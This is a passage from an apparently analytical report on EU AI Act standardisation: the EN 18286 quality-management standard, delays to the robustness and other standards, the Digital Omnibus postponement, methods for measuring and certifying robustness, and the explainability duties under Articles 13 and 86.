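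Legislators have since narrowed this third group. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amends the Act so that an AI component counts as a safety component only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. A component that only adds convenience or efficiency does not count. The Commission can also limit particular AI requirements for products whose own laws give equivalent protection.

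### EN 18286, the first harmonised standard for the Act

By October 2026, only one standard had completed the whole procedure: EN 18286, which covers the provider's quality management system. The project was approved in October 2024, according to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* ("pr" marks a draft). The public enquiry opened on 30 October 2025, according to CEN's *prEN 18286* (2025), and ran into January 2026. The formal vote closed on 11 June 2026.

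CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of changes in digital regulation. The Commission then cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, published in the Official Journal on 14 October, about two years after the project was approved.

The article that EN 18286 serves is Article 17. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* promises companies "a clearer route to demonstrate conformity" with the Act and names only that article. The enquiry draft, in CEN's *Artificial intelligence – Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), follows the article closely, as a comparison of headings shows:

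| What Article 17 requires the provider to have | Clause in the October 2025 draft |
|---|---|
| A strategy for complying with the Act | 4.4 |
| A division of responsibilities among staff | 5.3 |
| A risk management system | 8.1 |
| Procedures for design and development | 8.3 |
| Procedures for testing and validation | 8.4 |
| Procedures for managing data | 8.5 |
| Monitoring after the product is on the market | 9.4 |
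| A procedure for reporting serious incidents | 9.5 |

The draft of EN 18286 equates "quality" with compliance with all the duties that the Act places on providers, whereas general management standards relate it to customer satisfaction. The draft includes explicit requirements on risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It also has an annex on consulting the people a system affects, but this annex is informative and so not binding.

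The legal effect of the citation is less clear than the announcement suggests. According to the 2025 request, the presumption applies to Articles 9 to 15, which concern the AI system itself, and Article 40 of the Act as adopted in 2024 sets the same limit for high-risk systems. Article 17 is outside that range because it concerns the provider's organisation. On a strict reading, a provider that follows EN 18286 might therefore have strong evidence of compliance with Article 17 but no formal presumption. The difference may matter little in practice, because an authority would struggle to reject a quality system built on a standard that the Commission had assessed and cited for this purpose.

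Like other management-system standards, EN 18286 does not set a result that the model must achieve. A company could follow it in full, with a testing procedure, assigned staff and a plan for handling incidents, and still sell the X-ray network that relies on a scanner mark, because the tests would miss the fault if every test image carried the mark.

The draft also depends on documents that JTC 21 had not finished. For more detail on fundamental rights, it refers readers to an annex of the risk management standard, which was still a working draft when the enquiry began. The draft has no normative references, however, so a provider can follow EN 18286 without following any other standard.

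### The other requested standards

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated on 21 October 2026, lists EN 18286 as the only harmonised standard for the Act and describes the rest as still under development. The ten topics of the request stood as follows:

| Topic | Main article | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | In development; enquiry draft dated May 2026 |
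| Quality and governance of datasets | 10 | In development |
| Logging | 12 | In development; draft in circulation since July 2026 |
| Transparency and information for users | 13 | In development |
| Human oversight | 14 | In development |
| Accuracy | 15 | In development |
| Robustness | 15 | In development |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | In development; draft in circulation since July 2026 |
| Quality management | 17 | Cited on 14 October 2026 |
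| Conformity assessment | 43 | In development |

The three drafts with dates, all from CEN, are *AI Risk Management* (2026), numbered prEN 18228; *prEN 18229-1* (2026), on logging; and *prEN 18282* (2026), on cybersecurity. None gives a presumption of conformity yet. A provider can prepare by following a draft, but the national bodies may change the text or the Commission may decline to cite it.

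Standards arrive in roughly the order that the nature of deep learning would suggest. A committee can agree on how a company should assign responsibilities without agreeing on how to measure a neural network, but it needs agreed measurements to write a useful robustness standard. Staffing, disputes between members and other causes may also have affected the order, so it is only weak evidence that missing tests held up the technical standards.

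Standards for general-purpose AI models, such as those used in chatbots, are further behind. The Act allows harmonised standards for these models, but European Parliament Research reports that the Commission had not requested any by October 2026. Instead, the Commission points providers to a voluntary code of practice, which can help them show how they comply but gives no presumption of conformity.

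### Missed deadlines and faster drafting

The first request set a deadline of April 2025, but by September 2024 CEN and CENELEC had told the Commission about significant delays. On 23 June 2025, the Commission adopted a second request, which moved the deadline to 31 August. The Commission justified the new date by calling the subject "technically complex and novel", but the period of about ten weeks after adoption would hardly have been enough for an enquiry, let alone for drafting. CEN and CENELEC missed this deadline as well.

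In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to have the main standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two changes. First, a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for information and final comments. Second, if the national bodies approved a draft at the enquiry stage, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without a formal vote. JTC 21 would start work immediately on the next version, which would incorporate comments from the enquiry.

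One objection is that the small group takes over drafting, the stage at which participants have most influence. A consumer organisation or a small company can propose a different approach while a text is being drafted, but can do little more than ask for corrections once it receives a finished draft for "final comments". Openness was already a concern. A complaint to the European Ombudsman records questions put to the Commission in January 2025 about the transparency of CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts in JTC 21.

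Deferring comments can also make faults harder to correct. Suppose a hospital physicist points out during the enquiry on a robustness standard that its test would miss the scanner-mark problem. If the draft has enough votes, CEN and CENELEC could publish it with the fault and correct it in the next edition. But the Commission might cite the first edition, and providers would then build their products and paperwork around it. Replacing that edition would cost them money, which gives them a reason to resist the correction.

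CEN-CENELEC defend the measures as exceptional and temporary. They say that they consulted the organisations that represent small firms, consumers, workers and environmental interests in European standardisation, and that the enquiry remains open to all national members and stakeholders. This is a fair reply to concerns about participation, because people outside the committee normally comment during the enquiry. But the enquiry does less to ensure quality if those comments cannot change the text that providers will follow first. After its own assessment, the Commission could still refuse to cite a defective standard, but this would bring back the delay that the measures were meant to avoid.

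EN 18286 seems to have gone through the ordinary process with a formal vote, so it does not show how well the shortcut works. The Commission cited it three months after its adoption. At that speed, a standard published in December 2026 could be cited around March 2027. The request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission may need to extend it if any drafts are late again.

### The postponement of the high-risk duties

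Under the original Act, the duties for Annex III uses would have started on 2 August 2026 and those for AI in regulated products a year later. On the first date, the Official Journal would have listed no harmonised standards for the Act, so every provider would have had to prove compliance by its own means. Every provider of a biometric system would also have needed an assessment by a notified body or, for some public users, a market surveillance authority.

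The Digital Omnibus, which Parliament and the Council adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed the deadlines. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first deadline. The duties for Annex III uses now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, 12 months later than planned. In the preamble, Parliament and the Council say compliance was harder than they had expected because the standards were late and national authorities and assessment arrangements were slow to be set up.

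The Commission first proposed to tie the start of the duties to the availability of standards or other support, with the two later dates as a final limit. The adopted law has only the fixed dates, so providers can plan more easily and the industry cannot postpone its own obligations by drafting standards slowly. The duties will start even if the standards on accuracy and robustness are still missing.

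The delay leaves the people whom these systems affect with less protection. A bank may buy a loan-scoring system in early 2027 from a provider that has not carried out the risk management or testing in Articles 9 and 15, and only other laws will protect the applicants. According to the preamble, the changes should not reduce the level of protection the Act seeks. That may be true of the final rules, but it is hard to defend for the months before they apply.

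Whether the extra time justified this drawback depends mostly on when the remaining standards arrive. If the Commission cites them in March 2027, providers of Annex III systems will have about nine months to apply them. If it cites them in the autumn, providers will have only a few weeks, and many would have to begin work from drafts.

### Common specifications as a fallback

If the standards bodies fail to deliver, the Commission may write "common specifications" itself under Article 41 of the Act. It must consult an advisory forum, and representatives of the member states must vote, before it adopts the specifications as implementing acts. Under Article 43, providers of biometric systems can use these specifications as a substitute for harmonised standards. Following them gives a provider the same presumption of conformity as following a harmonised standard.

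The Commission may do this only if two conditions hold. First, CEN and CENELEC must have refused the request, missed the deadline, or delivered standards that depart from the request or neglect fundamental rights. Second, the Official Journal must cite no harmonised standard for the requirement, with no citation likely within a reasonable period. The missed deadlines appear to satisfy the first condition. The second is harder to satisfy while CEN and CENELEC have drafts in circulation and promise to publish them soon, even though they have made such promises before.

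Common specifications would also be less voluntary than standards. A provider that does not follow a harmonised standard must show that it meets the law, but one that does not follow a common specification must justify that its own solution meets the legal requirements at least as well as the specification would. If the Commission later cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, it must repeal the overlapping specification, so companies might have to adapt twice within a few years.

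The fallback could help where the committee has been slow or could not agree, for example on what a log should record. It would help much less with robustness, because the Commission would have to choose from the same tests as JTC 21 and would have no better evidence that a result from one hospital holds at another.

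## Robustness: what is measured and why results do not transfer

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment. Suggested means include backup systems and fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning after sale, its provider must also guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs become training data. A separate paragraph on cybersecurity covers deliberate attempts to change a system's outputs. Providers must state their accuracy figures in the instructions for use. The article also calls on the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks for accuracy and robustness.

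*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the Act's robustness and cybersecurity provisions. The terminology is also a difficulty, because machine-learning researchers usually count resistance to attack as a form of robustness.

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that robustness is not a fixed property of a system. A tester must decide which aspect of performance should stay stable and which changes the system should withstand. Different choices lead to different tests, and the same model can pass one and fail another.

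### Which performance has to stay stable

The simplest measure of robustness is the drop in performance under a perturbation, which is a defined change to the input such as noise or blur. If *A* is the share of inputs that a model gets right, then

drop = *A*(unchanged inputs) − *A*(perturbed inputs)

This works only if accuracy is the right measure. Suppose the pneumonia network from the earlier sections classifies 1,000 X-rays, 100 of which show pneumonia. On sharp images it detects 90 of the 100 cases and produces 50 false alarms, so it classifies 940 images correctly, or 94 per cent. On blurred images it detects only 70 cases but produces just 20 false alarms, so it classifies 950 correctly, or 95 per cent. Its accuracy has risen by one percentage point, but it misses three times as many cases, 30 instead of 10.

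A hospital would therefore want to watch recall, the share of real cases that the network finds, which fell from 90 to 70 per cent. Tamponi and colleagues give the example of a filter that selects safe videos for children. Precision, the share of selected videos that are safe, matters more there because hiding a few harmless videos does less damage than showing a harmful one. A shop trying to detect shoplifters may prefer high recall and accept false alerts.

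### Which changes the system has to withstand

Even with an agreed measure, the choice of perturbation can decide the result. Here are three invented models, tested on the same images:

| Model | Clean images | With noise | With blur | Drop with noise | Drop with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 90% | 62% | 4 points | 32 points |
| B | 91% | 78% | 87% | 13 points | 4 points |
| C | 70% | 68% | 67% | 2 points | 3 points |

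Suppose a standard permits a drop of five points. If it tests only for robustness to noise, model A passes and model B fails. If it tests only for robustness to blur, the results reverse. If it tests for both, both models fail. Any of these rules could be sensible for some users, since A may suit a hospital with an old scanner that produces grainy images, and B one whose patients often move during scans.

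Model C passes every version of the test, although it misclassifies about three images in ten. Models with low accuracy can more easily meet a limit on the drop in accuracy, so a standard also needs to set a minimum accuracy. It must also specify the strength of the perturbation, because model A's good result with light noise would give a buyer little information about its performance with heavy noise.

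The drafters of the helmet rule could list the conditions that mattered, but Tamponi and colleagues find no unambiguous way to list the relevant perturbations for AI in general. Which perturbations are relevant depends on the system's purpose, its input data and the type of model. For example, noise and weather affect images, while typing errors and changes of style affect text.

### Statistical tests

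The main international documents on robustness are in the ISO/IEC 24029 series. JTC 21 adopted the first part, an overview, for Europe in December 2023. That part, CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1* (2023), divides methods for assessing robustness into statistical, formal and empirical. As a technical report, it sets no requirements.

Statistical methods estimate robustness from a sample of inputs. The third part of the series, which ISO/IEC (2025) circulated as a draft in December 2025, describes several of them. One is to measure the drop in performance, as in the table above. Another is to change inputs in a known way and count how often the system responds wrongly. Testers can, for example, swap neighbouring letters in a sentence, or add a random web address to the end, and check that a program still classifies the sentence the same way.

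Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues developed this second approach for language in 2020 and called it CheckList. When they added random web addresses and usernames to tweets, three commercial programs for detecting positive or negative sentiment changed their output in roughly 10 to 25 per cent of cases. Such a test takes little work because the tester only compares two outputs and nobody has to label the tweets. But a program that gives the same wrong answer both times also passes.

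The quality of the comparison depends on the data. ISO/IEC distinguish between pairs of inputs that differ only in the property under test and two separate sets, one collected in normal conditions and one in abnormal conditions. Pairs would be a good way to find the scanner-mark fault, because testers could digitally erase only the mark from an image and see whether the diagnosis changes. With two sets of images from two hospitals, they would see a drop in performance but could not tell whether the mark, the scanner or the patients had caused it. But pairs work only for faults that someone has already thought of.

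ISO/IEC acknowledge that statistical methods are not "sound". These methods can find counterexamples, but finding none does not prove that none exist, and a test of a few thousand images can easily miss rare failures.

### Proving that an output cannot change

Formal methods aim at proof. The property they most often target is local robustness. A classifier *f* is locally robust at an input *x* if

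*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ within distance *ε* of *x*

The tester chooses *ε* and how to measure distance, for example as the largest change to any single pixel. A laboratory cannot try every *x*′, because even a small image has too many variants. A verification program instead calculates limits on what the network could output for all of them at once.

For example, a toy network has two inputs, *x*₁ = 0.6 and *x*₂ = 0.4, and each may vary by up to 0.1. One hidden unit computes *x*₁ − *x*₂ and the other computes *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.5. Both replace negative results with zero. The network's output is the second unit minus the first, and a positive output means "pneumonia". For the original input, the units give 0.2 and 0.5, so the output is 0.3.

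With the permitted changes, *x*₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and *x*₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. The first unit then lies between 0 and 0.4, and the second between 0.3 and 0.7. Subtracting the first unit's range from the second's puts the output between −0.1 and 0.7. This range includes negative numbers, so the program has not proved that the output cannot be negative.

Yet the true output never falls below 0.1. The calculated range is too wide because it combines the lowest value of the second unit with the highest value of the first, and no single input produces both. If each input may vary by only 0.05, the same arithmetic gives an output between 0.1 and 0.5, which proves that the diagnosis can't change.

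In a deep network these overestimates grow from layer to layer. A program can avoid them by splitting the problem into cases. Each unit is either "on" (its sum is positive) or "off" (the network replaces the sum with zero), and for any fixed pattern of on and off the network is a linear formula that a solver can check exactly. Both units in the toy network stay on, so there is only one case. But *n* units that could be either on or off give up to 2ⁿ patterns, which is more than 10¹⁵ for 50 units. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete for networks of this type, so nobody knows a method that solves every instance quickly. Good verification programs rule out most patterns without examining them, which helps a great deal in practice, but the number they must examine can still grow exponentially in the worst case.

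ISO/IEC (2023) covers these techniques in the second part of the series. The user describes the system and the requirement mathematically, then runs a formal method, which yields a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. Local robustness corresponds to the property the document calls stability. The document also covers sensitivity (whether the output changes only within limits), relevance (whether the inputs that influence the output are acceptable) and reachability (whether a machine controlled by the network can get into certain states).

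According to the document, formal methods can have trouble with large networks but are applicable to all types. That seems right in principle, but an inconclusive result is not much use to an assessor. A standard that required proof would also favour small networks, whether or not they were better at the task.

A proof of local robustness covers only the neighbourhood of one input, so a proof for one patient's X-ray doesn't carry over to the next patient's. It also doesn't establish that the diagnosis is correct, since a network can provably give the same wrong answer throughout that neighbourhood.

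### A certificate from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for networks that are too large for exact verification. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved its main result in 2019. It works as follows:

1. Take any trained classifier and an input *x*.
2. Make many copies of *x* and add random noise to each. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*.
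3. Run the classifier on every copy and output the most common answer. This vote is the "smoothed" classifier.
4. Calculate a lower limit *p* on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning answer.

If *p* is above one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every input whose distance from *x* is less than

*R* = *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Distance here is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels. Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so *R* is about 0.64.

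The reason is that moving *x* a short way moves the cloud of noisy copies only a short way, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. Cohen and colleagues showed that if *x* moves by a distance *d*, the probability of the winning answer can fall from *p* to as low as Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/*σ*), but no lower. In the example, a move of 0.3 could lower the probability from 0.9 to about 0.75, and it would take a move of at least 0.64 to lower it to one half.

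The certificate holds for every change within that radius, including any an attacker might choose, whereas a test covers only the perturbations it samples. But 0.64 is a short distance. For a black-and-white X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, brightening every pixel by one step moves the image a distance of about 0.88, which is outside the radius. The diagnosis would very probably stay the same, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it. Blur, rotation and a different scanner generally move an image much further.

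The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, so a provider relying on it must sell that version. Each diagnosis then needs many runs of the network instead of one. The provider also has to estimate the probability of the winning answer, because its true value is unknown. If the network gives that answer for 930 of 1,000 noisy copies, the lower bound on the probability is about 0.9, at 99.9 per cent confidence. If it does so for all 1,000, the bound rises to about 0.993 and *R* to 1.23. The same result for all of 100,000 copies would raise *R* only to about 1.9. More noise would also increase the radius, but it hides features that the network relies on, which usually lowers accuracy.

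### Field trials and benchmarks

The empirical methods in the first part of ISO/IEC 24029 rely on experiment, observation and expert judgement. They include field trials, benchmarking and a posteriori testing, in which people judge outputs after the system has produced them. Of the methods described so far, only a field trial exposes a system to changes nobody planned, and it does so in just one place and at one time.

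Benchmarks let researchers compare many models under identical conditions. Tamponi and colleagues name RobustBench as a benchmark for resistance to attack. A program searches for small changes to each picture that would make the model misclassify it, and the score is the share of pictures the model still gets right. This score can overstate robustness, because a better search might find more failures. A certificate can understate it, because a model may be stable well beyond the radius anyone can prove.

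On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, the RobustBench search may change each colour value by at most 8/255 of its range, which most people would not notice. In 2024 Sajjad Amini and colleagues raised the best score from 73.71 to 75.28 per cent, while leading models of that kind correctly classified well over 90 per cent of the unaltered pictures. On ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, they reached 62.12 per cent when the permitted change was smaller.

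RobustBench also keeps separate rankings for other definitions of distance and for everyday corruptions such as fog and blur. A model can rank high on one list but not on another, as with models A and B. The rules generally exclude classifiers whose outputs involve chance, so smoothed classifiers, which come with a certificate, do not fit the main ranking. These choices are reasonable for a research competition, but a law that required a minimum RobustBench score would make them conditions for selling a product.

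### From one hospital to another

All the perturbations so far alter an existing image. A distribution shift is a difference between the training data as a whole and the data the system receives in use, and it can occur even when no individual input looks abnormal. ISO/IEC give the example of a speech recogniser for the German spoken in Germany. Its intended domain includes background noise and rare loanwords but not Austrian German.

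A change in the mix of users can also change accuracy. Suppose the recogniser gets 95 per cent of men's words right and 85 per cent of women's. With equal numbers of men and women, its accuracy is 90 per cent. If a company installs it where 80 per cent of speakers are women, accuracy falls to 87 per cent, even though accuracy for each group is unchanged.

Tamponi and colleagues compare two published studies of medical images to show how far tests can diverge within one field. Both used convolutional networks, a common design for image recognition, to detect disease:

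| | Kidney cancer | Tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Stained tissue slides | Chest X-rays |
| Training data | The Cancer Genome Atlas | A hospital in Shenzhen, China |
| Test data | University of Aachen, Germany | Held-out Shenzhen images and an American collection |
| Change under test | Six kinds of attack, each at three strengths | A different population |
| Measures | AUROC before and after; share of successful attacks | AUROC before and after |

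AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Tamponi and colleagues say the tests differ because manipulation is a plausible risk in digital pathology, while the chest X-ray model has to work on new populations.

A network's resistance to tiny engineered changes does not show how well it reads American X-rays, so each needs its own test. Both tests use AUROC, which depends only on how a model ranks images and so would not change if a new scanner lowered every score by a fifth. But a hospital that raises an alarm above a fixed score would then miss more patients.

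Another weakness of the tuberculosis comparison is that its two datasets define the disease differently. The Shenzhen images show confirmed tuberculosis, while the American ones show features associated with it, alongside other lung abnormalities. Some of any drop in performance could therefore come from the change in definition. This problem is hard to avoid with separate datasets when hospitals keep their records in different ways.

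A 2018 study by John Zech and colleagues closely parallels the scanner-mark example. They trained a network to find pneumonia in X-rays from two American hospital systems. Its AUROC was 0.93 on new images from the same two systems, but 0.82 on images from a third. They also showed that a network could identify which system an image came from more than 99.9 per cent of the time. This was a useful shortcut for predicting pneumonia, because about 34 per cent of the images from one system showed the disease, compared with only about 1 per cent from the other. A network that used the shortcut would therefore have scored higher on held-out images from those two systems.

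WILDS, a benchmark for distribution shift that Tamponi and colleagues also mention, includes a similar task, in which a model is trained to find tumours in tissue slides from several hospitals. In the 2021 results, the model was right about 93 per cent of the time on slides from those hospitals and about 70 per cent on slides from a hospital not included in the training data. A provider that had tested only at the first group of hospitals could honestly have reported the higher figure.

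These drops are specific to the models and hospitals involved, and later training methods have reduced some of them. They therefore do not provide a general figure for how much accuracy a system loses when it moves to a new hospital. An assessor would need data from the hospitals that plan to use the system, but the provider may not know which hospitals those will be when it applies for its certificate.

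### When a change should leave the meaning alone

A small numerical change to an image usually leaves its content the same. In text, however, inserting the single word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a complete rewording may preserve it.

Some researchers define the distance between two texts as the number of words replaced with synonyms, which allows the same kind of guarantee as for images. The guarantee is then only as good as the list of synonyms. A thesaurus might list "chest pain" and "chest discomfort" as synonyms, but a doctor might not consider them equivalent. If a medical chatbot responds to them differently, the tester must decide whether this is a failure or reflects a relevant difference between the phrases.

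Tamponi and colleagues mention MedFuzz, a method that adds misleading patient details to medical exam questions. The test is valid only if these details do not change the right answer. Unlike a test that adds typing errors, which can run automatically, it needs a medical expert to check the altered questions, and experts may disagree.

The same difficulty arises with outputs, because a language model may give two equally good answers to the same question in different words, whereas a classifier either keeps its label or changes it. Testers often use another language model to judge whether two answers agree. That model's mistakes then affect the robustness score, and replacing it can change the score even if the tested system has not changed.

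People also use chatbots in ways that no list of rewordings anticipates. In 2025 Andrew Bean and colleagues gave several language models written descriptions of medical situations, and the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. They then asked 1,298 members of the public to work through the same situations with help from the same models. The participants identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases, no better than a control group without the models. Current models are much more capable and may be better at drawing out missing details, but a test that supplies a complete description can't measure that ability.

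### Limits that the provider sets

The draft third part of ISO/IEC 24029 goes furthest towards a usable requirement. An organisation must document the system's intended domain, choose perturbations, and test them separately and in meaningful combinations. Before each test, it must set and justify a threshold. The system counts as robust in a given respect if the drop in performance, the failure rate or the estimated probability of failure stays below that threshold.

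After release, the organisation must regularly collect data from actual use and check the system against the same thresholds, more often if the risk is higher. If the system keeps learning, it must perform well on both the old data and the new. The draft also warns that moving a network to different hardware can affect its robustness, because the new hardware may round numbers differently.

Regular tests on data from actual use would probably expose the scanner-mark fault, even if nobody had suspected it. An organisation can also make a system robust by having it detect unfamiliar inputs and hand them to a person. The tester then measures how well the system detects those inputs.

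However, the draft contains no numerical thresholds. Providers are to derive them from the task, the context and good practice. The provider of model A could document that noise is the main hazard for its customers, set a limit of five points and pass. The provider of model B could do the same with blur. Both would have followed the procedure, but a hospital would have to read their justifications, not just their statements of conformity, to tell how differently the models behave.

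ISO/IEC advise organisations to use two of the more mathematical methods in the draft only to compare models, not to judge a model in absolute terms. One method estimates the smallest change that would alter a decision, and the other measures how sharply curved the network's output is. The restriction is unusually frank for a standard and suggests that the drafters did not want every published metric to become a test.

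National bodies had until 27 April 2026 to vote on the draft, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). ISO later recorded the vote as closed and the document as still under development. Even a finished version would not by itself give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

### One standard for every kind of system

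In 2024, the Joint Research Centre warned that standards might be unable to prescribe how to measure robustness for every AI system. It said they should instead set general requirements for choosing metrics and for the conditions under which providers test their systems. It still wanted these requirements to be clear and prescriptive, with sector-specific rules only where necessary.

Tamponi and colleagues doubt that a standard can be both so general and so specific. They point out that the Commission's first standardisation request went further and expected standards to offer at least a range of technical options that providers could assess for a system's purpose. They propose general standards for vocabulary and principles, and separate standards that list the relevant perturbations for each domain. A public repository would collect recommended tests and benchmarks, and providers could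 suggest new ones.

The domain standards seem the most valuable part of this proposal. A list of perturbations for chest X-rays, agreed by radiologists and engineers, would stop the providers of models A and B from each picking the test that suits them. The repository could keep up with research, but a list that changes every few months could only be guidance and would not give a presumption of conformity. Providers would have a reason to suggest tests that their own products pass, so someone independent would have to filter the suggestions.

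### The European draft and its division

JTC 21 originally planned a single document on accuracy and robustness as Part 2 of prEN 18229, a framework on trustworthy AI. Part 1 was to cover logging, transparency and human oversight. ETUC reported in February 2026 that at the end of January the working group had dealt with the last requests to reconsider comments on Part 2. The text was about to go to the Commission for review before the public enquiry.

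It did not reach the enquiry in that form. The committee has since divided the framework by topic, so that Part 1 covers only logging and Part 2 covers transparency. CEN submitted Part 1 to enquiry on 28 May 2026. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project entry for Part 2 from the German standards institute DIN, still has the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", but its summary describes only transparency. DIN lists two new projects that began on 4 August 2026, prEN 18229-4 on accuracy and prEN 18229-5 on robustness.

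The standards bodies do not explain the division in their public entries. The most likely reason is that the Commission's request lists these topics as separate items, as StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* shows. Separate documents let the Commission assess and cite a finished text on logging without waiting for agreement on robustness. If so, the new arrangement would mainly be a way to keep the hardest topics from delaying the rest.

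A shortage of specialists may have contributed. In the same notice, StandICT.eu, an EU-funded project that supports European experts in standardisation, appeals for people who know about accuracy and robustness and calls the need urgent. The Commission may also have found faults in the joint draft during its review, but no published document confirms this.

Separating accuracy and robustness creates a technical problem, because measuring a drop in performance requires a performance metric. If Part 4 lets providers choose their accuracy metric, the robustness tests in Part 5 will depend on that choice. In the pneumonia example, a provider that reported accuracy instead of recall could show an improvement under blur. The drafters will need to link the two documents closely. They may also have to leave deliberate attacks to the cybersecurity standard, in line with the Act, although the ISO/IEC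 draft treats attacks as part of robustness.

StandICT.eu says Part 4 contains terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector. If Part 5 has the same scope, Tamponi and colleagues' objection to general standards will apply directly to it.

DIN lists a draft of the transparency part, dated January 2027, but none for accuracy or robustness. The drafters can reuse text from the joint document, so they may move faster than the August start suggests. But the quality management standard took about two years from project approval to citation, and its subject was easier. ETUC reports that the enquiry on that standard drew 1,288 comments and that the draft at first did not get enough votes. At the same pace, the robustness standard would arrive in August 2028, eight months after the duties for uses such as credit scoring begin. A provider of loan-scoring software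 may therefore have to choose its own perturbations and limits.

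## Explainability: what explanations show and how far they can be checked

Robustness tests can measure how often loan-scoring software goes wrong, but they do not explain why the bank rejected a particular applicant. The AI Act deals with explanations in Article 13, which covers what the provider must tell the bank, and Article 86, which covers what the bank must tell the applicant. Neither article includes a test of whether an explanation matches what the model computed.

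### What the rules ask for

The instructions for use under Article 13 are mostly documentation, meaning facts about the system as a whole, which a provider can supply without explaining any individual output. The European Commission's *Article 13*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, lists the intended purpose, the accuracy figures, the circumstances that could create risks and, "when appropriate", the system's performance for particular groups.

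Two other items concern outputs, but are required only "where applicable": a description of any features that help explain an output, and information that helps the deployer interpret it. An engineering guide, aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, treats explainability techniques as a direct way to supply both. The Act's preamble, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, goes further and states that deployers should understand how the system works. Nobody can fully do this for a deep network, but the preamble only guides how the Act is interpreted and creates no duties of its own.

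Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person affected by an individual decision can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This applies if the deployer relied on the output of an Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The person must also consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. If a bank refuses an applicant because of a risk score, the wording leaves open how much of the score itself the bank has to explain. The explanation "Our software rated you as high risk, and we refuse high-risk applicants" arguably covers both the system's role and the main element of the decision.

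The two articles also start at different times. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the delay to the high-risk duties covers the first three sections of Chapter III, which include Article 13. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a plain reading it has applied since the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. A bank could therefore owe an applicant an explanation more than a year before its supplier has any duty to help with one. The bank might reply that the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are also postponed.

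Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice found such a right in the General Data Protection Regulation. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, describes the case, in which an algorithm had judged a customer too unreliable for a phone contract. The court required the company to explain intelligibly the procedure and principles it had actually applied, and a mathematical formula would not be enough. The court suggested the company might instead tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result.

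BEUC wants explanations under Article 86 to meet the same standard and to reveal whether a system used biased data or lacked proper validation. The second request seems to be for documentation rather than an explanation, since a bank cannot tell from one applicant's score how the provider validated the software.

| Rule or document | Who informs whom | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider informs deployer | The system, with some help in interpreting outputs |
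| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer informs affected person | One decision |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | No duty; guidance | Methods for explaining outputs or models |
| prEN 18229-2 | Provider, once the standard is final | Transparency of the system |

ISO/IEC TS 6254, the 2025 specification on explainability, defines an explanation loosely, as something that can express either a rationale or a justification. A rationale identifies causes that affected the system's decision. A justification gives information that would be sufficient for the decision, whether or not the system used it. Suppose a network refuses a loan applicant because of their postcode, but the bank's letter cites high debts, which would also have been sufficient. The letter is a justification, so it counts as an explanation even though it doesn't mention the postcode.

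The specification also allows explanations for end users to prioritise comprehension over faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model computed. This makes sense for an applicant who wants to know what to change, but less sense for an authority checking for discrimination. In its draft, ISO/IEC (2025) listed over-interpretation and "excessive persuasion" among the concerns about explanations.

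The European draft prEN 18229-2 may make Article 13 more specific. According to StandICT.eu, the draft covers terminology, requirements and guidance on transparency for any sector. *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from the German association for electrical engineering (VDE), still described it as a draft on 3 November and presented explainability as supporting transparency. ISO/IEC, by contrast, exclude transparency from their concept of explainability. A provider could therefore follow ISO/IEC TS 6254 closely and still have little of the documentation required under Article 13.

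### Dividing an output among the inputs

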